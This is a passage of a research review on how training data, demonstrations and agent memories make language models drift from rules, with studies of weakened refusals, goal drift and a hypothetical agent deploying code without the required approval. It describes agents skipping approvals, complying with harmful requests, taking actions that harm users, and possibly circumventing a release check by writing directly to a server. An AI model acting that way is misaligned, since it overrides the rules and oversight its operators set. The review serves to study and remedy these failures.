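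The evidence is weaker for models the researchers did not train. They classed a pattern as familiar to a model if the model answered correctly with it, and as unfamiliar otherwise. Rewording a prompt the model got wrong will usually produce another wrong answer, so part of the gap comes from this method. They also call their results for GPT-4o and Llama 4 speculative, because they do not know what data those models were trained on.

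In a safety test, researchers added instructions from two other training tasks to 1,000 harmful requests for OLMo-2-7B. One instruction came from a reasoning task whose training data contained no refusals. Placing it before the request cut the refusal rate from 40% to 2.5%. But the instruction also changed what the model was being asked to do, so the model may have treated the harmful request as material for another task. Instructions from a mathematics task raised the refusal rate in eight of ten versions, which does not fit the idea that any pattern from refusal-free data suppresses refusals.

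### Training on worked reasoning

Developers often fine-tune models on long worked solutions to improve their reasoning. *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (Fu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this makes models follow instructions less reliably. Its benchmark, MathIF, adds one to three constraints, such as a word limit or a ban on commas, to each of 420 mathematics problems, and a program checks whether the answer meets them. The best of 23 reasoning models met every constraint on only 51% of problems.

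To isolate the effect of training, the researchers fine-tuned four Qwen2.5 models on 18,000 correct solutions written by a larger reasoning model. They also tried reinforcement learning. The table gives the share of problems on which each model obeyed all constraints.

| Model | Before | Worked solutions | Reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning with a format reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
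| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 10.0% | 7.9% | 9.5% | 11.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16.0% | 7.9% | 10.5% | 14.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 9.3% | 7.9% | 8.3% | 7.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 9.8% | 8.1% | 7.9% | 7.9% |

Fu and colleagues describe a consistent decline in instruction following after training on worked solutions, but only the 7B model's decline is clearly larger than chance would explain. That model obeyed all constraints on 67 problems before training and 33 afterwards. The other three models each did so on 6 to 9 fewer problems after training, but they had obeyed so rarely before it that their counts could not have fallen much.

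Models probably keep the ability to follow constraints after such training. When the researchers repeated the constraint at the end of the model's reasoning, Qwen3-32B's rate of full compliance rose from 44% to 59%, though its share of correct solutions fell from 70% to 64%. A model that had lost this ability would gain little from a reminder. Long reasoning also puts more text between the constraint and the answer, and that distance, rather than the training examples, may cause some of the loss.

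Constraints can also make models worse at solving the task. *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on long reasoning improves general performance but seems to make models more vulnerable to this effect. The MathIF results only partly support this. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a model trained solely on worked solutions, solved 60% of the problems without constraints and 36% with them. Another such model, s1-32B, fell only from 63% to 61%.

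Fine-tuning can also change a model's refusals. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) compared reasoning models trained in three ways with matched ordinary models. Of the three methods, fine-tuning on reasoning traces preserved the original behaviour least.

### Harmless data and weaker refusals

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) showed that fine-tuning on even ordinary, harmless data can weaken refusals. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 on datasets such as Alpaca, which pairs everyday instructions with helpful answers. Both models became less safe, but the decline was smaller than after training on harmful examples. Qi and colleagues suggested that the models might have forgotten their safety training, or that learning to be helpful might conflict with refusing.

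In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested the first explanation on 138 fine-tuned versions of eight open models. In 84 of these versions, compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points.

The type of data made a large difference. With a light form of fine-tuning on 1,600 examples, Alpaca, a collection of instructions and answers, weakened refusals in all 21 versions of the seven main models, by a median of 22 points. Two other such collections weakened refusals in 18 and 15 of the 21 versions, respectively. Mathematics problems and medical exam questions had little effect, except that mathematics weakened refusals in OLMo-2-13B by 23 to 35 points. Versions that differed only in their random seed varied by up to 26 points.

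To find out what the models still recognised, the researchers trained a probe on each original model. A probe is a simple classifier that reads a network's internal activity, here to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. They applied the same probe, unchanged, to the fine-tuned versions and measured how well it still separated the two kinds of request:

separation = (mean score for harmful requests − mean score for harmless requests) / spread of the scores.

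Every fine-tuned version had between 97% and 113% of the original separation at the last token of the request, including one that complied with 92% of harmful requests. At the marker just before the answer begins, versions with weakened refusals kept a median of 38%, compared with 87% for the others. Among versions of the same original model, those with weakened refusals always kept less of the separation at this marker than the others did.

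So these models still had information about which requests were harmful, but it had less influence by the time they began to answer. In the simplified sorting model, this could mean a stronger tendency to answer or a weaker effect of a request's harmfulness. A similar change may explain why, before OLMo's preference training, harmless examples in the prompt made it more likely to answer harmful requests.

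The probe can show that information is present, but not that the model uses it. Cao and colleagues do not claim that the change at the final marker causes the weaker refusals. A probe for the length of the request also lost accuracy there, so fine-tuning alters that position in general. On requests from other collections, versions with weakened refusals kept a median of 84% of the separation at the end of the request, so the distinction may survive slightly less completely than the main results suggest.

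*RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on the GSM8K maths problems substantially weakened the safety behaviour of Llama-3.1-8B, whereas Cao and colleagues found that the model kept its refusals after training on the same data. The two studies may have used different training settings or safety tests, so developers can't assume that fine-tuning on narrow, harmless data will preserve a model's safety behaviour.

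### Narrow training that leaves other instructions intact

An older result seems to contradict much of this. In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned two base models on one task at a time, such as writing poems from titles. Most of the resulting models still gave sensible answers to unrelated requests, although the researchers had expected that a model trained only on poems might answer everything with a poem.

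The table shows how often a judge preferred each model's answers to those of a model trained on varied instructions. A score of 50% would mean the two were equally good.

| Training data | Llama-2-7B | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 5% |
| Python code | 17% | 10% |
| Mathematics problems | 24% | 30% |
| Poems | 23% | 22% |
| Recipes | 15% | 22% |
| Chess games | 2% | 6% |

Models fine-tuned on chess were the exception, and they answered almost everything with a list of moves. Models trained only on answers, without the instructions, scored about 43%. Hewitt and colleagues infer that pre-training had already taught the models which answers fit which instructions, and that fine-tuning only had to get them to answer.

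Both sets of findings can be true because the trained style depends on the input. The model trained on mathematics problems answered in their style when a request resembled them, but otherwise showed only traces of it, such as four hash signs and a number at the end of an answer about something else. In the simplified sorting model, *b* is therefore large for prompts like the training ones and small for others. A ban on `sorted` appears in a sorting task, where the habit is strongest.

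Resemblance might also explain why everyday instructions weakened refusals more than mathematics problems did. A harmful request is usually phrased like an ordinary instruction and rarely resembles a mathematics word problem.

The studies also measured different things. Hewitt and colleagues had a judge compare the overall quality of answers, and they began with models that hardly followed instructions, so training could only improve them. Asking the recipe model for a recipe without an ingredient list would have tested whether it could follow an instruction that conflicted with its training.

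### Remedies in the training data

The best-supported remedy is to correct only the point where an answer breaks the rule. In *Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits*, Yakovleva, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-32B to follow instructions about its written reasoning, such as which language to use. A program or another model finds the first violation and replaces as little text as possible. Qwen3-32B continues from the corrected text, and the process repeats until the whole answer complies. Training then raises the probability of only the replacements, which are less than two tokens long on average.

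For comparison, the researchers trained another copy on every token of the same corrected answers. They also tried reinforcement learning, training on full reasoning traces from a GPT model, and a version of the editing method that kept collecting new mistakes as the model improved.

| Training | Trained instructions | New instructions | Olympiad mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13% | 2% | 61% |
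| All tokens of the corrected answers | 40% | 5% | 61% |
| Full traces from a GPT model | 92% | 63% | 43% |
| Reinforcement learning | 64% | 30% | 60% |
| Corrections only | 87% | 68% | 57% |
| Corrections only, continually updated | 97% | 34% | 59% |

The first two columns of figures show how often the model obeyed instructions, and the last shows how often it solved difficult problems that came without instructions. Training on the corrections alone worked far better than training on the full answers that contained them. In a 2,000-token answer with 20 corrected tokens, the corrections make up 1% of the text, and training on the rest mostly reinforces what the model already does.

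Continually updating the corrections gave Yakovleva and colleagues their best result on the trained instructions but halved the model's compliance with new ones. The model had therefore learned particular rules more than a general tendency to follow instructions. Tests of a remedy should include constraints that are not in the training data.

Changes to reinforcement learning have had smaller effects. In the MathIF experiments, an extra reward for using the right markers around the reasoning recovered most of the instruction following that the 7B model had lost, but it did not help the two mathematics models. Limiting a small model's reasoning to about 1,000 tokens during training raised the rate at which it followed every instruction from 17% to 19%, while its average mathematics score fell from 36% to 29%.

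Pairs of examples that differ only in a constraint should in theory teach a model to follow it. One prompt asks for a sorted list, and the answer calls `sorted`. The other prompt also bans `sorted`, and the answer uses a loop. The model can reduce its loss on both only by responding to the ban. Preference training, which helped OLMo follow stated instructions, varies the answer instead of the prompt. No published study appears to have measured the effect of varying only the constraint. Shaib and colleagues recommend varying the sentence patterns within each subject for a similar reason, but they didn't test that either.

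Another common suggestion is to mix general instruction data into a narrow training set. This might preserve obedience to ordinary requests, but in experiments by Cao and colleagues, general instructions with helpful answers weakened refusals the most. A developer who tries this should include prompts with constraints and harmful requests with refusals, then test both behaviours after training.

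## Agents that imitate demonstrations and their own past actions

Developers can check training data before they use it, but an agent keeps producing examples after its release, and nobody has to write or read them.

### How the input fills with examples

An agent's input may contain a recorded demonstration, records of past tasks and the agent's own earlier steps, in addition to its rules and the user's request. Some systems, such as those that *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) examines for unwanted drift, keep the runs that received good feedback. When a new request arrives, software retrieves the records of the most similar tasks.

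When a rule changes what an agent may do, retrieval by similarity still returns records from before the change, because the request looks the same.

Suppose an agent maintains a company's website. It has successfully released new code five times, each time by running the tests, building the program and calling `deploy`. The company then adds a rule to the system prompt: "Get a release manager's approval before every deployment." A user asks for a sixth release.

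1. The software retrieves the five old records, because their requests are almost identical to the new one. None of them mentions approval.
2. The agent runs the tests and builds the program, which the rule allows. Its current task now matches the beginning of all five records.
3. In every record, the next action is `deploy`. The rule requires the agent to ask for approval first.
4. If the agent calls `deploy` anyway, the new code goes live without an error, and the software stores the run as a success.

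The five old records were valid examples when they were made, but the sixth records a violation. On the seventh request, the agent may retrieve all six with nothing to mark the sixth as a violation. Because a log of commands leaves out conversations, even a careful agent might wrongly infer from the old records that somebody always arranges approval in advance.

Waiting for approval also delays the task, so an agent might skip approval even if it has seen no examples of doing so. Giving the agent five equally long records of unrelated tasks would show how often that happens. Making approval instant in half of the trials would show how much the delay matters. No published study appears to have tested this case in full, but several have tested parts of it.

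### Recorded demonstrations

*How Should Agents Read Demonstrations?* tested Claude Sonnet 4 on 85 Google Slides tasks. The agent tried each task three times without a demonstration and three times with each of four versions of the same recorded actions. It passed a task if at least two of the three attempts succeeded.

Two versions were flat logs that listed clicks and keystrokes in order. The other two were hierarchical, with steps grouped under named subgoals such as selecting the title. The fuller hierarchical version also listed the conditions that had to hold before and after each subgoal, and marked values that applied only to the recorded task.

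For 42 of the tasks, the description said precisely what to do.

| Result | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Passed with and without demonstrations | 31 |
| Passed only with a demonstration | 3 |
| Failed with a flat log, but passed without one or with the fuller hierarchical version | 2 |
| Passed without a demonstration, failed with every version | 2 |
| Failed in every condition | 2 |
| Other | 2 |

The two tasks that the agent failed with every version are the clearest cases of imitation. It succeeded on all three attempts without a demonstration, but when given one, it copied coordinates or colours that did not suit the new task and failed every time. This happened even with the version that marked task-specific values.

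The agent had nothing to gain from copying the wrong values, and the extra text did not affect most other tasks, so an incentive and input length are both unlikely explanations. But two tasks are a very small sample. The descriptions also stated what the result should be without forbidding any method, so the study did not test a prohibition.

The other 43 tasks had vague descriptions, such as making a slide look more professional. The agent passed 33 of them without a demonstration, 37 with a flat log and 39 with the fuller hierarchical version. The paper recommends hierarchical formats based on these results, but the evidence for choosing them over flat logs is weak. With either format, the agent passed the same six tasks that it had failed without a demonstration. The only difference was that with the flat log it also failed two tasks that it had passed without one, and a difference of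 two tasks could easily be chance (*p* = .50).

One of those two tasks was to make a title and subtitle consistent. The flat log mixed the steps for both, and the agent confused them. Subgoals can clear up this kind of confusion, but they can only organise recorded steps. Grouping the five old releases under headings would not add the missing request for approval.

### Memories of past tasks

Agents also repeat mistakes from their own records. In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied three agents built on GPT-4o-mini. One answered questions about health records by writing code, one planned a car's path, and one identified attacks on a computer network. Each began with 100 to 180 records in its memory and retrieved one to four of them per task. The table shows how often the agents succeeded under four policies for adding new records.

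| New records added | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17% | 41% | 60% |
| All | 13% | 32% | 60% |
| Those a language model approved | 31% | 37% | 61% |
| Those that matched the known answer | 39% | 51% | 63% |

Two of the agents did worse when they stored everything than when they stored nothing new. Xiong and colleagues also found that the more closely a retrieved task resembled the current one, the more closely the agent's output resembled the stored output. This correlation is weak evidence of copying, because similar tasks often have similar correct answers.

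In a better test, the researchers kept the driving agent's retrieved tasks but replaced its stored answers with correct ones, and its performance immediately improved. The number of records stayed the same, so input length cannot explain the difference. With the strictest policy, the gap closed after about 2,000 tasks.

The driving agent had no incentive to choose a bad path, so this is good evidence that agents reproduce errors in their memories. But no rule forbade the copied answers, so the experiment does not show whether an agent would repeat an action that its instructions prohibit.

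Deleting a bad lesson from an agent's memory may not remove its influence. Wang and colleagues describe how an agent can act on a faulty lesson, store the resulting run, and later infer the same lesson from that run. They support this account with associations between earlier and later lessons, which do not establish cause. In the invented case, if the company deletes the lesson "deploy once the tests pass", the agent can infer it again from the five stored releases.

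### Harmless experience and harmful requests

*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that learned only from harmless tasks. Afterwards, all seven models tested carried out harmful requests more often, both on the web and in a simulated household.

To control for input length, the researchers removed the retrieved experience for five of the models and lengthened the system instructions by the same amount. The table shows the share of harmful web tasks that the agents carried out.

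| Model | Before learning | With experience | Longer instructions instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 51% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 79% | 68% |

Experience raised the average by 12.2 percentage points, while longer instructions raised it by 1.4. In the household, experience raised it by 6.5 points and longer instructions lowered it by 0.7. Length therefore explains little of the decline in safety. However, extra instructions differ in kind from records of past tasks. A test with equally long records of unrelated work would show whether the experience has to resemble the harmful request.

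Imitation caused only part of the decline. The researchers examined cases in which experience had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. In 18% to 39% of the household cases, depending on the model, the main cause was that experience helped the agent format its output correctly. Before that, the agent had failed at the harmful task rather than refused it, so these cases are not example-induced violations. They made up at most 17% of the web cases.

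In the remaining cases, the agent reused steps that were harmless in their original setting, such as lighting something or opening a container and putting an object inside. Zhao and colleagues argue that an agent learns from such records how to finish a task but not when to decline one. This might explain why all seven agents became less safe, whereas harmless examples in ordinary conversations made some models safer. The main rule involved again came from training, so the results do not show how well the agents would have followed a stated ban.

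*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger drop in refusals for a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B. The agent refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code at first, but only 54.4% after three rounds of learning from ordinary programming tasks. The share of successful attacks rose from 0.6% to 20.6%, so about a quarter of requests then ended in neither a refusal nor a successful attack. This experiment had no control for length.

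Another of their experiments combined imitation with an incentive. In 40 cases from sales, customer service, medicine and finance, the agent saw past actions and the feedback on them. One service agent saw that refunds had earned high ratings and offered a refund that nobody had requested. In more than 60% of cases, leading models chose actions that had scored well but harmed the user or the company. No model did so without the record of past actions and feedback.

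The memories clearly caused this behaviour, but they contained both an action to copy and a reason to choose it. Giving every past action the same rating would separate their effects. In the invented case, the word "success" in the five old records could act much like a high rating.

### Earlier steps in the same task

A developer can switch off an agent's long-term memory, but the agent still needs the record of its current task. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (McMillan, 2026) measured how well an agent followed a simple rule as this record grew. Coding agents such as Claude Code read a file of project rules at the start of each session. The tested rule, placed in this file, required the agent to begin every function it wrote or changed with the comment `// @tracked`. A function is a named block of code that performs one job.

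A program checked 16,050 functions from 1,650 sessions. None of the functions written without the rule had the comment, compared with about two-thirds of those written with it in the main experiment. The length of the file (25 to 500 lines), the rule's position in it and the number of rule files made no detectable difference. Adding a second file that banned such comments didn't either, as 63.7% of functions had the comment without the ban and 64.1% had it with the ban. The evidence for no effect is strong for file length and the conflicting rule, but the experiment could have missed effects of up to about 6 percentage points for the rule's position and the number of files.

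The agent followed the rule less often as a session went on. On average, each additional function reduced the odds of compliance by 5.6%, so a compliance rate of 70% would fall to 57% ten functions later. The decline varied greatly between tasks.

| Task | Functions per session | Had the comment | Change in odds per function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a login system | 16.0 | 73% | None detected |
| Rework an existing sidebar | 17.5 | 45% | −4.5% |
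| Build an analytics page | 15.0 | 71% | −16.9% |

McMillan noticed the decline only while analysing the data, and treats it as a finding for others to replicate. Imitation is one possible cause, because each function without the comment becomes an example of breaking the rule and could lead to more omissions. But after omitting the comment, agents still included it in 55% of the functions that followed.

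Growing distance from the rule could explain only part of the pattern. On the analytics page, in component files, which contain reusable parts of a page, the share of functions with the comment fell from 98% early in the session to 14% late in it, but the share stayed high in page and layout files. An incentive to omit the comment is an unlikely cause, because the comment takes almost no effort to write.

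The sidebar task, which had the lowest rate, was the only one that mainly involved changing existing code. None of that code had the comment, so it was full of examples that used to be valid. The low rate is consistent with imitation, but the task also differed from the others in many other ways. Researchers could isolate imitation by preparing two sessions that differ only in whether the first ten functions have the comment, then comparing the eleventh function in each.

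### Goal drift and inherited habits

Goal drift is an agent's gradual departure from the goal in its instructions. *Technical Report* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) studied it in a simulated investment fund. The system prompt told the agent either to maximise profits or to minimise carbon emissions, and news reports and emails then pushed it towards the other goal. All four models drifted to some extent. The researchers link the drift to the models' growing tendency to continue patterns as the input gets longer.

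In *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026), newer models first ran the fund by themselves for 30 steps, and almost none of them drifted. The researchers then had these models take over after 30 steps in which the older GPT-4o-mini had drifted from its profit goal. They measured drift as

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 · (*S* − *W*) / *T*,

where *S* is the money in stocks that serve the goal, *W* the money in stocks that do not, and *T* the total budget. If the agent has invested everything, drift is simply the share in the wrong stocks. A fund with 70% in the right stocks and 30% in the wrong ones has a drift of 0.3.

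Without extended reasoning, Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash continued GPT-4o-mini's drift and usually increased it. The reasoning versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash usually recognised the correct goal but struggled to return to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently recovered.

Neither length nor the messages pushing the other goal can fully explain this, since the same models had resisted those messages for 30 steps of their own. But the models also inherited GPT-4o-mini's investments and a record that included messages praising the drift. In a related experiment, several models put new money into the right stocks but didn't sell the old ones, so part of their drift score came from inaction. Most models recovered from an inherited habit much more easily in a simulated emergency room, where the agent had to put a queue of patients in order.

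Another experiment by Menon and colleagues most closely matches the invented case. An agent pursued profits for 15 steps, as its system prompt required. The researchers then edited the prompt to require low emissions, and the agent continued for 10 more steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to adopt the new goal. The reasoning version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually adopted it, and the GPT and Gemini models did so reliably.

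The first 15 steps were valid when the agent took them. But the researchers changed the prompt at the start of the input instead of adding a new message at the end, so the input read as though the emissions goal had always applied and the agent had violated it from the start. Editing a system prompt in the middle of a task can make previously valid examples appear to contradict it.

The messages in the last 10 steps also favoured profits, so the experiment does not separate the effect of imitation from that of pressure to break the new rule. Running the last 10 steps alone, with the same messages, would help to distinguish them.

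Whether a model follows the system prompt over a contradictory user message is a poor predictor of whether it resists drift. When a user message openly contradicted the system prompt, Qwen3-235B followed the system prompt more often than every other model except the two from OpenAI, but it was among the most likely to inherit drift or keep its old goal after the system prompt changed. The Gemini models usually obeyed the user in that test, but reliably switched goals when the system prompt changed.

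### Filtering memories

Xiong and colleagues also tried deleting records. Under the strictest policy for adding records, deleting those that had repeatedly led to poor results raised the health-records agent's accuracy from 39% to 43%. Also deleting rarely used records kept accuracy at 43% and reduced the memory from 1,012 records to 248.

These filters need a reliable judge. Deleting the records that had led to poor results lowered the network agent's accuracy from 61% to 53% when a language model judged the records instead.

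Wang and colleagues tested a different filter, which keeps records of past runs but discards the lessons inferred from them after each task. The table compares agents' success rates with and without stored lessons.

| Model and task | Stored | Discarded |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout, household tasks | 27% | 55% |
| Llama 4 Scout, online shopping | 34% | 46% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, household tasks | 93% | 96% |
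| Qwen3-Coder-Next, online shopping | 47% | 54% |

All these filters select for success, and all five direct releases succeeded. A filter for the invented case would have to check each record against the current rules and recheck it whenever a rule changes.

Adding examples of good behaviour can also make agents less useful. When Zhao and colleagues included records of refusals, agents completed fewer harmful tasks but also fewer harmless ones. Records of approval requests might similarly teach an agent to ask for approval when no rule requires it.

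### Storing the rule with each record

A record of a past action could include the rules that applied at the time, for example "no approval required on this date", so that the agent could see why the old method had been acceptable. No published study appears to have measured the effect of such labels. In the Google Slides study, adding conditions to each subgoal did not raise the pass rate on vague tasks, but the study did not test changed rules.

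Shao and colleagues tested a general warning that told agents to use their memories only for reference and to decide independently. The coding agent's refusal rate rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, recovering about 28% of what it had lost. In the cases with past ratings, the share of harmful choices fell from 71.8% to 51.4%. A label on each record would give the agent a more specific reason not to repeat the recorded action.

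### Restating rules before an action

McMillan recommends software that repeats a rule while the agent works, but did not test it. In sessions where the agent itself mentioned the rule, 72% of functions had the comment, compared with 63% in other sessions. The sessions may have differed in other ways, so the difference doesn't show that mentioning the rule helped.

Shao and colleagues gave agents software projects with hidden malicious code and asked them to turn the projects into tools. Qwen3-235B refused 7% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash 3%. When the prompt told them to assess each project's safety first and refuse unsafe ones, both refused about 69% of the time. The study compared prompts with and without this instruction, so a reminder of a rule already in the prompt may help less.

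In the experiment with inherited investments, GPT-5-mini consistently returned to its goal only when the system prompt said that the budget included stocks it already held. Most other models improved little or not at all.

### Checks that do not depend on the model

In 756 of McMillan's 1,150 main sessions, the agent left out the required comment at least once. The program that counted these omissions could also reject the code until the agent added the missing comments. McMillan recommends such automatic checks, but the experiment did not measure how well agents respond to them.

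In the invented case, the release system could refuse every `deploy` call that lacks a code from the release manager. The agent could still imitate the old records, but its first attempt would fail. The check would also improve the agent's memory, because the new record would contain a rejected release followed by a request for approval.

A failed call also clearly shows the agent that the old method no longer works. The chess players found another solution in that situation, although some models in Ye's experiment kept avoiding the only tools that still worked. An agent might also try to get around the check by copying files directly to the server, so the company would have to deny it permission to write there.
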